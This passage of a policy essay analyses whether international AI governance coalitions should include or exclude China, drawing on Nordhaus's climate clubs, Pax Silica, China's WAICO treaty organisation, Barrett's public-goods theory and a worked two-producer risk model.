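Joining leaves the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off without the tariff on outsiders, but $44.1 billion a year better off with it. The whole change comes from trade. As a member, the United States gains $36.7 billion by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders, and as an outsider it loses $15.6 billion to other countries' tariffs.

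The tariff has to rise with the club's target carbon price, because a higher target makes joining much more expensive without a matching rise in the penalty for staying out. At a carbon price of $25, a 2% tariff was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff secured more than 90% of the possible gain. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside. At middling tariffs, most countries preferred to pay the tariff than join, so the world's average carbon price was lower than when the club had asked for only $50.

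China is one of the 15 regions. In a run where the United States preferred a carbon price of $28 and the EU $38, China preferred $14. Yet it joined the coalition in 63% of the cases with a tariff. This is the strongest theoretical support for letting a coalition go first, because a country that would have argued for a weaker rule may still accept a stronger one if refusing would leave it worse off.

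AI coalitions differ from Nordhaus's club in ways that mostly weaken the comparison. Small tariffs make money for the countries that charge them, whereas a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sale. A tariff also ends when the outsider joins, but American chip controls stay in place even if a Chinese laboratory starts testing its models properly, so they slow the laboratory down without giving it a reason to test. Amodei's terms of entry would be extremely hard for China's government to accept, which puts his coalition closer to the club with a $100 carbon price than to the one at $25. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and he left out catastrophic thresholds, beyond which damage becomes unlimited. He thought these thresholds would raise a different set of problems, but they are a central worry in AI.

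Companies face a similar choice when a coalition controls access to its markets. In an invented example, a company based outside the coalition makes $2 billion a year from customers inside it, and following the coalition's rules would cost $1.5 billion a year. It complies if:

profit at stake × share it cannot replace elsewhere > cost of complying

Suppose a company makes $2 billion a year in profit from the coalition's markets, and following the coalition's rules would cost it $1.5 billion a year. If it can't replace any of that profit elsewhere, it complies and keeps $500 million. If it can replace half by selling to other countries, it leaves and keeps $1 billion. Leaving is more profitable whenever it can replace more than a quarter. The coalition could win back a company that can replace half by reducing the cost of compliance to less than $1 billion a year. Other markets can therefore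 weaken a rule even if their governments had no part in writing it.

This pressure works best on companies that sell their products. A developer that releases its models for free may have little income in coalition countries to lose. A company can also offer one version of its product inside the coalition and another elsewhere, in which case the rule protects only customers inside the coalition. Some outsiders have nonetheless adopted rules they did not write, and those cases test the argument better than a hypothetical company does.

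### The coalitions of 2025 and 2026

Pax Silica leaves China out, but its main purpose is to secure supplies, not to write rules for AI. The United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed its founding declaration in December 2025 (Hudson Institute, 2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next. Ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at the June 2026 summit, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The home governments of ASML, TSMC and Nvidia, the three companies that dominate key steps in making advanced chips, have thus all backed the initiative in some form.

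The declaration attached to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) is about trade and investment. In it, governments promise to cooperate on semiconductors, minerals, energy and data centres, to reduce excessive dependence on others, and to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technologies. The declaration sets no tests for AI models or limits on what they may do, and it is not legally binding. One project described by Tanner and colleagues would speed shipments of chips and minerals through customs, beginning with a pilot in Panama.

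Values do not explain Pax Silica's membership very well. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates among the participants, and none of the three is a democracy. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* noted that critics have called the initiative unfocused and centred on the United States, and have faulted it for leaving out Canada and Mexico. For a supply-chain pact, a country's minerals, money or ports may matter more than its politics. A coalition that hoped to write rules against AI-powered repression would have to select its members more carefully.

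At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which does deal with regulation. The version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs commits them to "Pro-innovation Regulation" that helps companies to test, deploy and expand AI systems. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised it as a promise to put pro-growth policies ahead of strict rules. So the year's largest AI coalition to exclude China asked for less regulation. In the Downs model, a small group produces a strict rule because its founders want one, but the United States, the main founder here, did not want one.

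The G7 came closer to Amodei's plan. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that leaders meeting in France that June discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the meeting to call for a US-led coalition that would set international rules, and Canada agreed. The leaders also adopted declarations on children's safety online. Tanner and colleagues described a move towards a shared framework among advanced economies, covering issues such as how chatbots speak to children. Here like-minded countries are writing rules for how AI behaves, though on a subject where they have little reason to fear Chinese competition.

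The meeting came at an awkward time for the idea of trusted access. A week earlier, the US order against Anthropic's two models had cut off every foreign user, including customers in Britain and Japan, both founding members of Pax Silica. Nordhaus's club holds together because members can count on escaping the penalty. A country that might lose the best models whether or not it belongs has less reason to accept the club's rules and more reason to consider the free models and the rival organisation China was offering.

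### Ryan's objection and a possible reply

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute about a week after Amodei published his essay, Ryan (2026) welcomed Amodei's call for binding regulation at home but criticised the international half of his plan. Ryan argues that an engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI system would not stop at the coalition's borders, and that checking for such dangers requires access to the places where they arise, which may be outside the coalition. Ryan also thinks countries are unlikely to cooperate with a system that others designed. Amodei had compared AI to nuclear weapons, but the nuclear age produced a treaty and an inspection agency built for rivals as well as allies.

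Amodei could reply that most of the activity is already inside his coalition. About three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is in the United States, so American inspectors could see more of frontier development than any UN body could without American consent. Waiting for universal agreement would leave all of it unregulated. This is a good answer for dangers from American companies, but it does little about a dangerous open-weight model from China, which was Ryan's point about borders.

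A precedent Ryan cites also supports Amodei's case. Ryan acknowledges that talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. He concludes that governments should start designing ways to verify AI agreements early. The collapse could also suggest that a universal negotiation can take ten years and produce nothing, while Amodei thinks AI might transform the balance of power in one or two. But the country that rejected the draft is also the intended leader of Amodei's coalition, which would give it even more power to decide how strict the rules will be.

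On legitimacy, Amodei could say that his proposal excludes countries only until they meet the standards. The political conditions make it hard to believe that China's exclusion would be temporary. He could strengthen the reply by splitting the coalition in two. Only countries that met the conditions on repression could share chips or join the defence arrangements, but any government could sign up to the safety tests. China could then accept rules on biological weapons or loss of control without first changing its political system. Amodei's call in September for cooperation with China went some way in this direction.

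The role of developing countries would remain a difficulty. Ryan noted that they appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although many would suffer badly from an AI-assisted epidemic or cyberattack because their hospitals are weak and their computer networks are poorly defended. Ryan wants the countries most at risk to have a central part in setting standards for tests, and the UN General Assembly to open a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability. That process would need the United States as much as China. When the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva three weeks later, the United States took part only at working level, and its representative spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

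## China's own position and the organisation it founded

On 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at China's Belt and Road Forum. The Initiative is a short statement of principles based on the equality of states. Huang reports in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that it gives every state the same right to build and benefit from AI, regardless of its size, strength or form of government. China wanted governments to discuss any new AI institutions within the UN, where developing countries hold a majority. It also condemned "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions and export controls, and objected to dividing countries along ideological lines. These principles imply that a group like the G7 has no right to write rules for everyone, however good the rules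 are.

Much of the rest would have been familiar to the delegates at Bletchley. China called for testing AI systems according to their risk, keeping AI under human control and working together against its misuse by terrorists. But it also made national sovereignty a separate principle. Its diplomats had submitted a position paper in Geneva a year earlier that asked for regulation suited to "national conditions".

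China developed this position in two later documents. Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. According to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), the plan's principles include safety as well as sovereignty and development, and in it China calls the UN the "main channel" for building a global framework. In June 2026 China published a white paper on the international system as a whole, "More Just and Equitable Global Governance". *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi used the paper's launch news conference to invite all parties to join the AI organisation that China was preparing. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the organisation as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide.

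China is not alone in complaining about who gets represented. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, made the same complaint that November in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), which called AI governance badly fragmented and said developing countries were seriously under-represented. The complaint about fragmentation is awkward because China had just added another organisation.

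Sunak wanted to include China because he thought a serious strategy needed the leading AI powers. Beijing argues instead that every state has a right to take part, so Laos has as much right as China. Even if that is correct, including every state may not produce strict rules. In July 2026 Xi asked for a framework based on consensus, which would let a government block demanding rules by withholding its agreement. If it can also appeal to its national conditions, it has a second way to refuse them. Barrett's treaty models also suggest that strict rules are unlikely, since large groups of states tend to agree on little when the gains from cooperating are large.

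China also applies the doctrine unevenly. In Shanghai Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a reference to American chip controls. *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (The Strategist, Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2026) called this "particularly rich" from a government that treats access to its own rare earths as a security matter. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) noted that Reuters and the Financial Times reported that month that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models.

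### From a speech to a treaty

Li proposed WAICO on the day he presented the Action Plan. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said that the organisation would first draft technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join. Almost a year later, on 16 July 2026, Wang and representatives of 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters.

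The founders reportedly include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. No major Western democracy signed, but Brazil and Indonesia hold competitive elections, and Kazakhstan also takes part in the American-led Pax Silica. Many governments attended the accompanying conference without signing. It drew officials from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

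Eight more countries signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reported. Later that month Russia's government accepted the agreement and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). China therefore apparently keeps the treaty's records as well as hosting the organisation.

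Thirty-eight countries are about a fifth of the UN's membership. China had found it easier to gather support for looser commitments. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI and development, and China and Zambia lead a "Group of Friends" on the subject, which holds seminars and includes eighty countries and UN bodies. Fewer governments have taken the bigger step of signing a treaty.

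### What members have agreed to

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) lists the organisation's aims, functions, structure, decision-making and membership as subjects the agreement covers, but gives no voting rules or budget. It is therefore unclear whether a majority can bind a member that disagrees, and how much of the cost China will carry. The funding matters because if China pays for nearly everything, the organisation could be open to all and still do mostly what China wants.

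Xinhua was more specific about WAICO's work, listing three priorities. The first is to help developing countries build and use AI through training, joint research and technical cooperation; the second is to match countries that have technology with countries that need it, and to encourage open-source development; and the third is to support the UN. Ma's guidelines, which were to come first in 2025, are not among them. WAICO may still pursue them in another form, because *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications ministries, lists harmonising technical standards among its main functions.

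Xinhua also reassured prospective members that joining would not affect their cooperation with anyone else or place unnecessary limits on their AI development. That makes WAICO easy to join, but it also means members have so far promised very little about how they build or use AI.

If WAICO did adopt strict rules, they would not cover the largest producer. A WAICO rule on large training runs would cover between 15% and 25% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, depending on how many countries joined China, compared with 85% for a rule written by every country except China. WAICO would have more reach over open-weight models, where Chinese developers lead.

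The organisation's help is also modest so far. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, or 1,000 a year for all of them together. He also announced cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union. The centres could matter more than the courses if they come with computing power.

### Fifteen ways of governing AI

To see how WAICO differs from its rivals, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, read the founding texts of 15 AI governance bodies and instruments. They recorded who may join each one and placed its breadth on a scale from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. They then scored how much each text emphasises certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of the scores:

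orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A text that stresses only rights and safety scores −2, and one that stresses only the other three scores +3.

| Body or instrument | Who may join | Breadth | Orientation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 |
| China's 2023 Initiative | Any state | 1.00 | +1.5 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | 1.00 | +1.0 |
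| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club members | 0.40 | +2.0 |
| African Union strategy | States in the region | 0.33 | +1.5 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | States with shared values | 0.30 | −1.5 |
| Council of Europe convention | States with shared values | 0.40 | −1.5 |
| EU AI Act | States in the region | 0.33 | −2.0 |

Guey and colleagues found that bodies that screen members by their values lean towards rights and safety, while bodies open to all lean towards sovereignty and development. Apart from WAICO, only China's Initiative combined universal membership with a strong focus on development, and it is a declaration with no organisation behind it. They conclude that WAICO fills a gap. None of the eight Western and like-minded instruments in the sample makes closing the global divide in AI a central aim, but six of the other seven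 do.

The gap is believable, but the link between open membership and a focus on development is weaker than it looks. The four bodies that screen members for their values average −1.25, and the four open to all average about +1.1. But two of those four are China's, and the other two, from UNESCO and the UN, average +0.5, the midpoint of a scale that runs from −2 to +3. The scale adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1. The BRICS statement also scores as high as WAICO, although BRICS chooses its members. The simplest explanation is that poorer countries write about development and richer ones about risk, whatever the admission rules of the bodies they join.

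Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They disclose their scores and data so others can check them, but had not yet tested whether independent readers would score the texts the same way. Their draft dates from June 2026, before the agreement existed, so they coded WAICO from what China said it would be.

Founding texts are a poor guide to conduct. In 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration calling for an end to mass surveillance, which Huang notes would have banned China's own practices. Likewise, the Council of Europe's members chose to emphasise rights in writing, but one would have to look at how their police use AI to learn how much difference that made.

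### Would China have built it anyway?

Adan warned in 2023 that countries left out of AI talks might join a coalition led by China. Guey and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "competitive regime creation", a term from the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane for dissatisfied states building new institutions to contest the rules of existing ones. China's actions in 2023 seem to fit this pattern. In July its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, complained to the Security Council that a certain developed country was building "exclusive small clubs". In August Xi proposed the BRICS study group on AI, and in October he announced the Initiative.

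But Huang reads Zhang's complaint as an attack on American chip controls, which are a different kind of exclusion from being left out of rule-making. Britain had already invited China to Bletchley when Xi announced the Initiative, and China attended two weeks later. Three years later, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society spoke to people in Chinese AI industry and government circles around the Shanghai conference. Their main grievances were export controls and the American blacklists of Chinese firms, which a seat at the G7 would not have removed.

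China had also succeeded inside the UN, where it won its General Assembly resolution a year before Li proposed WAICO. Basu writes that Beijing has been wary of American-led internet governance since the 1990s and gradually acquired the means to promote an alternative. He also thinks that the United States created an opening. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, five months before Li's proposal, Vice President JD Vance made clear that Washington's priority was to win the AI race, and the administration later cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff and budget.

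There is a precedent in development finance. China had belonged to the World Bank for more than thirty years when Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013. It thought its share of the World Bank's votes was too small for its economy, and it founded a new bank in which it had the largest share. Membership of an existing body therefore did not prevent China from founding a rival. A larger say in the existing bodies might have prevented it, but nobody can know.

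Internal Chinese papers from before 2023 would help to settle the question for AI if they showed officials already planning an organisation. The behaviour of other countries is easier to observe. Guey and colleagues predicted little overlap between WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, a body founded in 2020 around human rights and democratic values. Most of WAICO's known founders fit that prediction, but Brazil and Serbia had already joined the partnership when they signed up for WAICO, so exclusion can't explain their choice. If Western governments later open one of their technical bodies to China and China then loses interest in WAICO, exclusion was probably the main cause.

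On present evidence, exclusion seems to have helped China recruit other countries to its organisation more than it motivated China to found one. Beijing had its own reasons for wanting to lead an organisation, and closed clubs gave it an argument to which developing countries were receptive.

### What the critics fear

In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) worry about the rules China would spread. Chinese regulation covers what data developers may use to train a model, what the model may produce and what reviews it must pass before the public can use it. Much of this regulation protects the Communist Party. For instance, a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank has a "sensitive politics" category that includes territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. If other countries adopted similar standards,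 Chinese companies would find it easier to sell there, and American companies would face extra costs and political dilemmas.

Graylin's conversations in Shanghai support part of this. His contacts said that Chinese regulators understand safety mainly as control of information, and that most laboratories pay little attention to the risk of losing control of an advanced system. The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security", so two governments could sign the same sentence about AI safety with different dangers in mind. But a leading safety researcher at the conference joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

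It is less clear how WAICO would make anyone adopt a Chinese benchmark, given the assurance that membership brings no unnecessary limits. Standards are more likely to spread through products. Basu points out that a Chinese language model might censor discussion of the right to protest wherever people use it, and a country can import such a model without joining WAICO.

The Strategist doubts that China can turn attendance into agreement. It cites the treaty against placing weapons in outer space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. Few countries took it up, and even some governments that wanted a binding treaty did not support it. The comparison is fair if China asks WAICO's members to accept binding limits. It is less relevant to WAICO's offer of training and technology, which 38 governments have already signed up for. Basu wrote in May that developing countries had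 not backed China's new institutions. By August several dozen had, though most have still not joined.

These critics distrust China's aims about equally but recommend different responses. The Strategist calls for liberal powers to strengthen AI governance together before China can write the rules. Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to take part in multilateral bodies and shape them, because Beijing gains influence and a better reputation whenever the United States stays away, even if China's own engagement is partly for show. Their case for universal bodies rests on American self-interest and requires no trust in China. Graylin goes further, suggesting that Western governments seek observer status in WAICO, help write its standards for evaluating models, and connect its training programmes to an AI fund that Guterres has proposed at the UN.

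## The case for deciding subject by subject

On a middle view, whether China should help write an AI rule depends on the rule's subject. China should take part where one careless producer could harm everyone, as with models that help people make biological weapons. Like-minded countries should write rules without China where the rules express political values, such as limits on police use of face recognition, or where writing them means sharing sensitive technology, such as methods for protecting model weights from theft.

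GovAI came close to this view before the Bletchley summit. Ben Garfinkel and Lennart Heim, reporting on a workshop of experts, thought that global AI governance would probably fail if it never included China, because export controls would only delay China's ability to build high-risk models. Like Adan, they thought that taking part early makes a country more committed, and China was still forming its own AI rules. One participant opposed inviting China. Garfinkel and Heim accepted that China's presence could put off other guests, cause more disagreement and discourage open discussion of some subjects. They suggested that smaller side meetings would partly solve these problems.

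Someone still has to decide which subjects belong in the side meeting. Britain put the agreement on testing models there, a doubtful choice by the standard of the middle position. A developer that fails to test for dangerous abilities could harm people everywhere, so China should have been included. But good tests also reveal a model's abilities and how to draw them out, so they are sensitive technology.

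*Pragmatic pluralism*, a report from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), recommends starting with problems that governments share, not with principles they would first have to agree on. The report examines 327 documents that four international bodies issued on AI between 2015 and 2024. Two of these, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, include both the United States and China. The others are the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. All four prioritised the same ten themes but chose different tools. To reduce bias in algorithms, for instance, the Asia-Pacific forum favours supervised trials, while the African Union wants training data that reflect African cultures. Turobov and colleagues conclude that governments can cooperate without identical laws.

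This is encouraging mainly for easy subjects. All four bodies strongly emphasized climate and education, where Turobov and colleagues expect little geopolitical friction. The G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, relied on high-level, non-binding principles because its members could not easily agree on detailed rules. That leaves open whether rivals could write a strict rule on weapons.

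### How countries' efforts combine

Barrett's *Global Public Goods* (2006) gives a firmer basis for sorting subjects. A global public good benefits every country, including those that do nothing to provide it. Barrett distinguishes three ways countries' efforts can combine to produce one.

For some problems, only the total effort across countries matters. A tonne of greenhouse gas does the same damage wherever it comes from, so every cut helps. AI-assisted fraud is roughly similar. A country that shuts down scammers on its territory reduces the number of victims worldwide, whatever other countries do. A coalition without China can therefore reduce fraud, although some scammers may move elsewhere.

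Other goods depend on the weakest participant. A disease that survives in one country can spread again, so eradication requires every country to eliminate it. Barrett also placed defence against bioterrorism in this group. He expected countries to spend too little on preventing attacks and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. He reasoned that each country would receive only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of prevention and could not rely on the others. An AI example is withholding the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen, which fails if even one developer publishes such weights online.

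The remaining goods depend on the single best effort. Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines for Americans, and other countries then used them too. Research on AI safety can work like this, because a laboratory that finds a reliable way to detect deception by a model can publish it for everyone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a joint Safety Project that would share its safety findings worldwide but could keep or license commercially valuable inventions. It said the American and British governments, leading laboratories and civil society groups would probably start the project, because countries differ in how seriously they take the risks.

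An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Three countries put 8, 6 and 1 units of effort into a problem. A strict rule for the first two adds 2 units to each country's effort, and a weaker rule for all three adds 1 unit to each.

| What determines the result | No rule | Strict rule for two | Weaker rule for all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total effort | 15 | 19 | 18 |
| Weakest participant | 1 | 1 | 2 |
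| Single best effort | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The strict rule does better when the result depends on total effort or on the single best effort, but it achieves nothing when the result depends on the weakest participant.

A subject can move from one row of the table to another. Inventing the polio vaccine took one good laboratory, but eradicating polio requires every country to vaccinate. Similarly, a coalition could invent a safeguard without China and still need Chinese developers to use it. Rules that express political values fit the table less well. A limit on face recognition mostly protects people in the countries that adopt it, so those countries lose little if China stays out.

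Even where the outcome depends on the weakest participant, a treaty open to every country may not be the best tool. Barrett warned that treaties can be unsuitable in such cases because every country needs to take part. AI is easier in one respect, since few countries yet have developers that could build the most dangerous models. But joining an agreement is not enough if it requires too little. When the respiratory disease SARS broke out, China belonged to an international system for reporting epidemics. It kept the outbreak secret without breaking the rules, which required reports only of plague, cholera and yellow fever.

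### Two producers and one disaster

Suppose that two producers each have a 4% chance every year of causing a disaster that would harm both. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is:

joint risk = 1 − (1 − first producer's risk) × (1 − second producer's risk)

Suppose two producers each have a 4% chance of causing harm in a given year, independently of each other. Without a rule, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.84% a year. A strict rule that binds only one producer would cut that producer's risk to 1% and leave the other's at 4%, for a combined risk of 4.96%. A weaker rule that both accept would cut each producer's risk to 2.5%, for a combined risk of 4.94%.

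| Case | Insider's risk | Outsider's risk | Joint risk in a year | Joint risk over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 4% | 4% | 7.84% | 55.8% |
| Strict rule, outsider carries on as before | 1% | 4% | 4.96% | 39.9% |
| Weaker common rule | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.94% | 39.7% |
| Strict rule, outsider races | 1% | 6% | 6.94% | 51.3% |
| Strict rule, outsider imitates | 1% | 2% | 2.98% | 26.1% |

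If the outsider carries on as before, the strict rule and the common rule are almost equally good. If it takes more risks to overtake its cautious rival, the strict rule loses most of its benefit. If it copies the insider's methods, the strict rule is much better. If racing and imitation were the only possibilities, the strict rule would give the lower expected risk as long as the chance of racing was below about 49%.

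The middle position therefore needs a correction. Leaving one producer out may be safer even here, where either could harm everyone, which is supposed to be the reason for including both. The producer that remains included was dangerous too, so making it much safer is a large benefit.

Observers disagree about whether China would race. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread China's capabilities. (The missile gap was a nonexistent Soviet lead that Americans feared around 1960.) Gan's model gives more reason for concern, because a leader that moves more slowly than its follower's own research gets overtaken unless it finishes first. Even a slowdown that preserves the lead shortens the time the follower later needs to catch up. Both can be right if China is far enough behind that it could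 exploit a long American slowdown but not a brief one. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* argues that a slowdown should come with a serious effort to secure matching restraint from China.

The common rule is vulnerable to cheating. If the outsider signs it but stays at 4% while the insider complies, the joint risk is 6.4% a year, which is higher than under the strict rule with an outsider that carries on as before. A July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, predicts that China would cheat in this way. It claims that Beijing favours arms control for AI partly because it "intends to cheat", knowing that American law would hold American companies to the agreement while the Communist Party let Chinese ones ignore it. The paper compares this with Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. The two legal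 systems do differ, which would make it easier for China to cheat, but this doesn't show that China plans to.

### Threatening trade restrictions to get an agreement

Since so much depends on how the outsider responds, the insider could try to change that response. The legal scholar Peter Salib, writing with Simon Goldstein, proposed doing this with a threat in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They were writing in October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower frontier development. They argue that China will reject any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" (trade restrictions that would hold China back) to get a mutual agreement.

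Their aim is cooperation. In an earlier article, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argued that collaboration was the rational American response to China's progress. The proposal differs from lasting exclusion because China can avoid the penalty. Under a conditional threat, China agrees if:

value of the deal > value of racing − cost of the restrictions

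If chip controls stay in place whatever China does, they give it no incentive to accept a deal, unlike Nordhaus's tariff, because the harm to China is the same either way. The formula also implies that a deal freezing the American lead requires a harsher threat, because such a deal is worth less to China.

In his work on public goods, Barrett gives two tests for a threat. It has to be severe enough that the other country would rather cooperate than take the punishment, and credible, meaning that the country making the threat would be better off carrying it out than backing down. The two requirements tend to conflict, as they did in his treaty models.

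A threat to restrict China's access to chips could be severe. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes chip shortages as the greatest threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and notes that China still depends on foreign firms for advanced chipmaking equipment. But the United States already restricts sales of chips and equipment, so it has less left to threaten. It would have to tighten the controls much further or offer to relax existing ones.

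Credibility is the bigger problem. China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Lawfare, and can withhold them in response to US restrictions. In 2025 Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, then reversed the decision within months. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interpreted the reversal partly as an implicit admission that China's pressure, including its control of raw materials, was working. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that the administration has no coherent strategy and is "auctioning access to the highest bidder". If Washington sells exceptions, it will have trouble convincing Beijing that its next restriction is serious.

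A threat to cut trade more widely would be even harder to believe. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in lost sales over a decade. He recommends a "Goldilocks solution" between complete containment and complete cooperation. The legal obstacles are smaller. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ended the president's use of emergency powers to set tariffs, but Truth on the Market's *The End of Free-Range Tariffs* points out that the president has other ways to impose them. The ruling also did not concern export controls.

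China also has to believe that the United States would lift the restrictions after a deal. That promise may be harder to keep than the threat, because more chips, the concession China most wants, would help it catch up faster if it later broke the agreement. Washington could reduce this risk by supplying chips only to data centres that inspectors can visit. With that condition, a narrow threat over chips is believable enough to be worth trying, but a threat to the whole trading relationship probably isn't.

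### When subjects affect each other

The same general-purpose model can write a school essay, find a software flaw and explain how a virus spreads, so it does not belong to one subject. A filter that stops it from discussing pathogens can also stop it from discussing a political protest, so two governments could adopt the same safeguard for very different purposes. The line between safety and commercial technology is also unclear. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and the Safety Project would have had to decide whether to publish or license it.

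China may also refuse to treat subjects separately. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which uses much of Beijing's vocabulary, presents export controls and "technological blockades" as obstacles to cooperation on AI. On this reasoning, a country that denies China chips weakens its case for asking China to help with safety. China has linked subjects before. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks with the United States, despite their clear common interest in the subject, because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.

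Salib's proposal links subjects too, by making trade depend on an AI agreement. Once Washington does that, it can hardly object if Beijing makes AI safety depend on chips or Taiwan. The threat could also damage an already fragile relationship, which Evan Medeiros of Georgetown University described as an unstable equilibrium on the Trivium China Podcast's *Nobody Knows*. The hosts thought that neither government knew how far it could push the other.

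Some cooperation has survived bad relations. In November 2024, while American chip controls were in force, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* recounts. Unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have lasted longer, with twelve rounds since 2019, through a trade war, a pandemic and a crisis over Taiwan, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. They produced a shared glossary of AI terms in national security. But neither government pays for these talks, and the glossary doesn't limit what anyone can do. In the nuclear agreement, each side gave up an option it probably didn't want.

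The two governments have tried to keep their official AI agenda narrow. Before the presidents met in May 2026, Bessent named two AI risks for them to discuss, weaponisation and runaway AI, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. Before their September meeting, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but that narrower cooperation on the worst dangers was possible. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) expected little agreement of any kind in *AI Safety*. The September meeting produced no formal AI agreement, so a narrow agenda was not enough by itself.

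Other proposals would require less of both sides. MacCarthy, in *How the US and China Can Step Back*, would have the two countries begin by sharing information about risks, without expecting an agreement yet. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and brakes that both sides can enforce, and thinks these could work without trust.

### Four disputed points

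Much of the disagreement about China comes down to four factual questions, and each would change a number in the two-producer example.

1. **Does an absent producer undo the rule?** It does most of the damage if it races, raising its risk from 4% to 6%, or if restricted activity moves to its territory.
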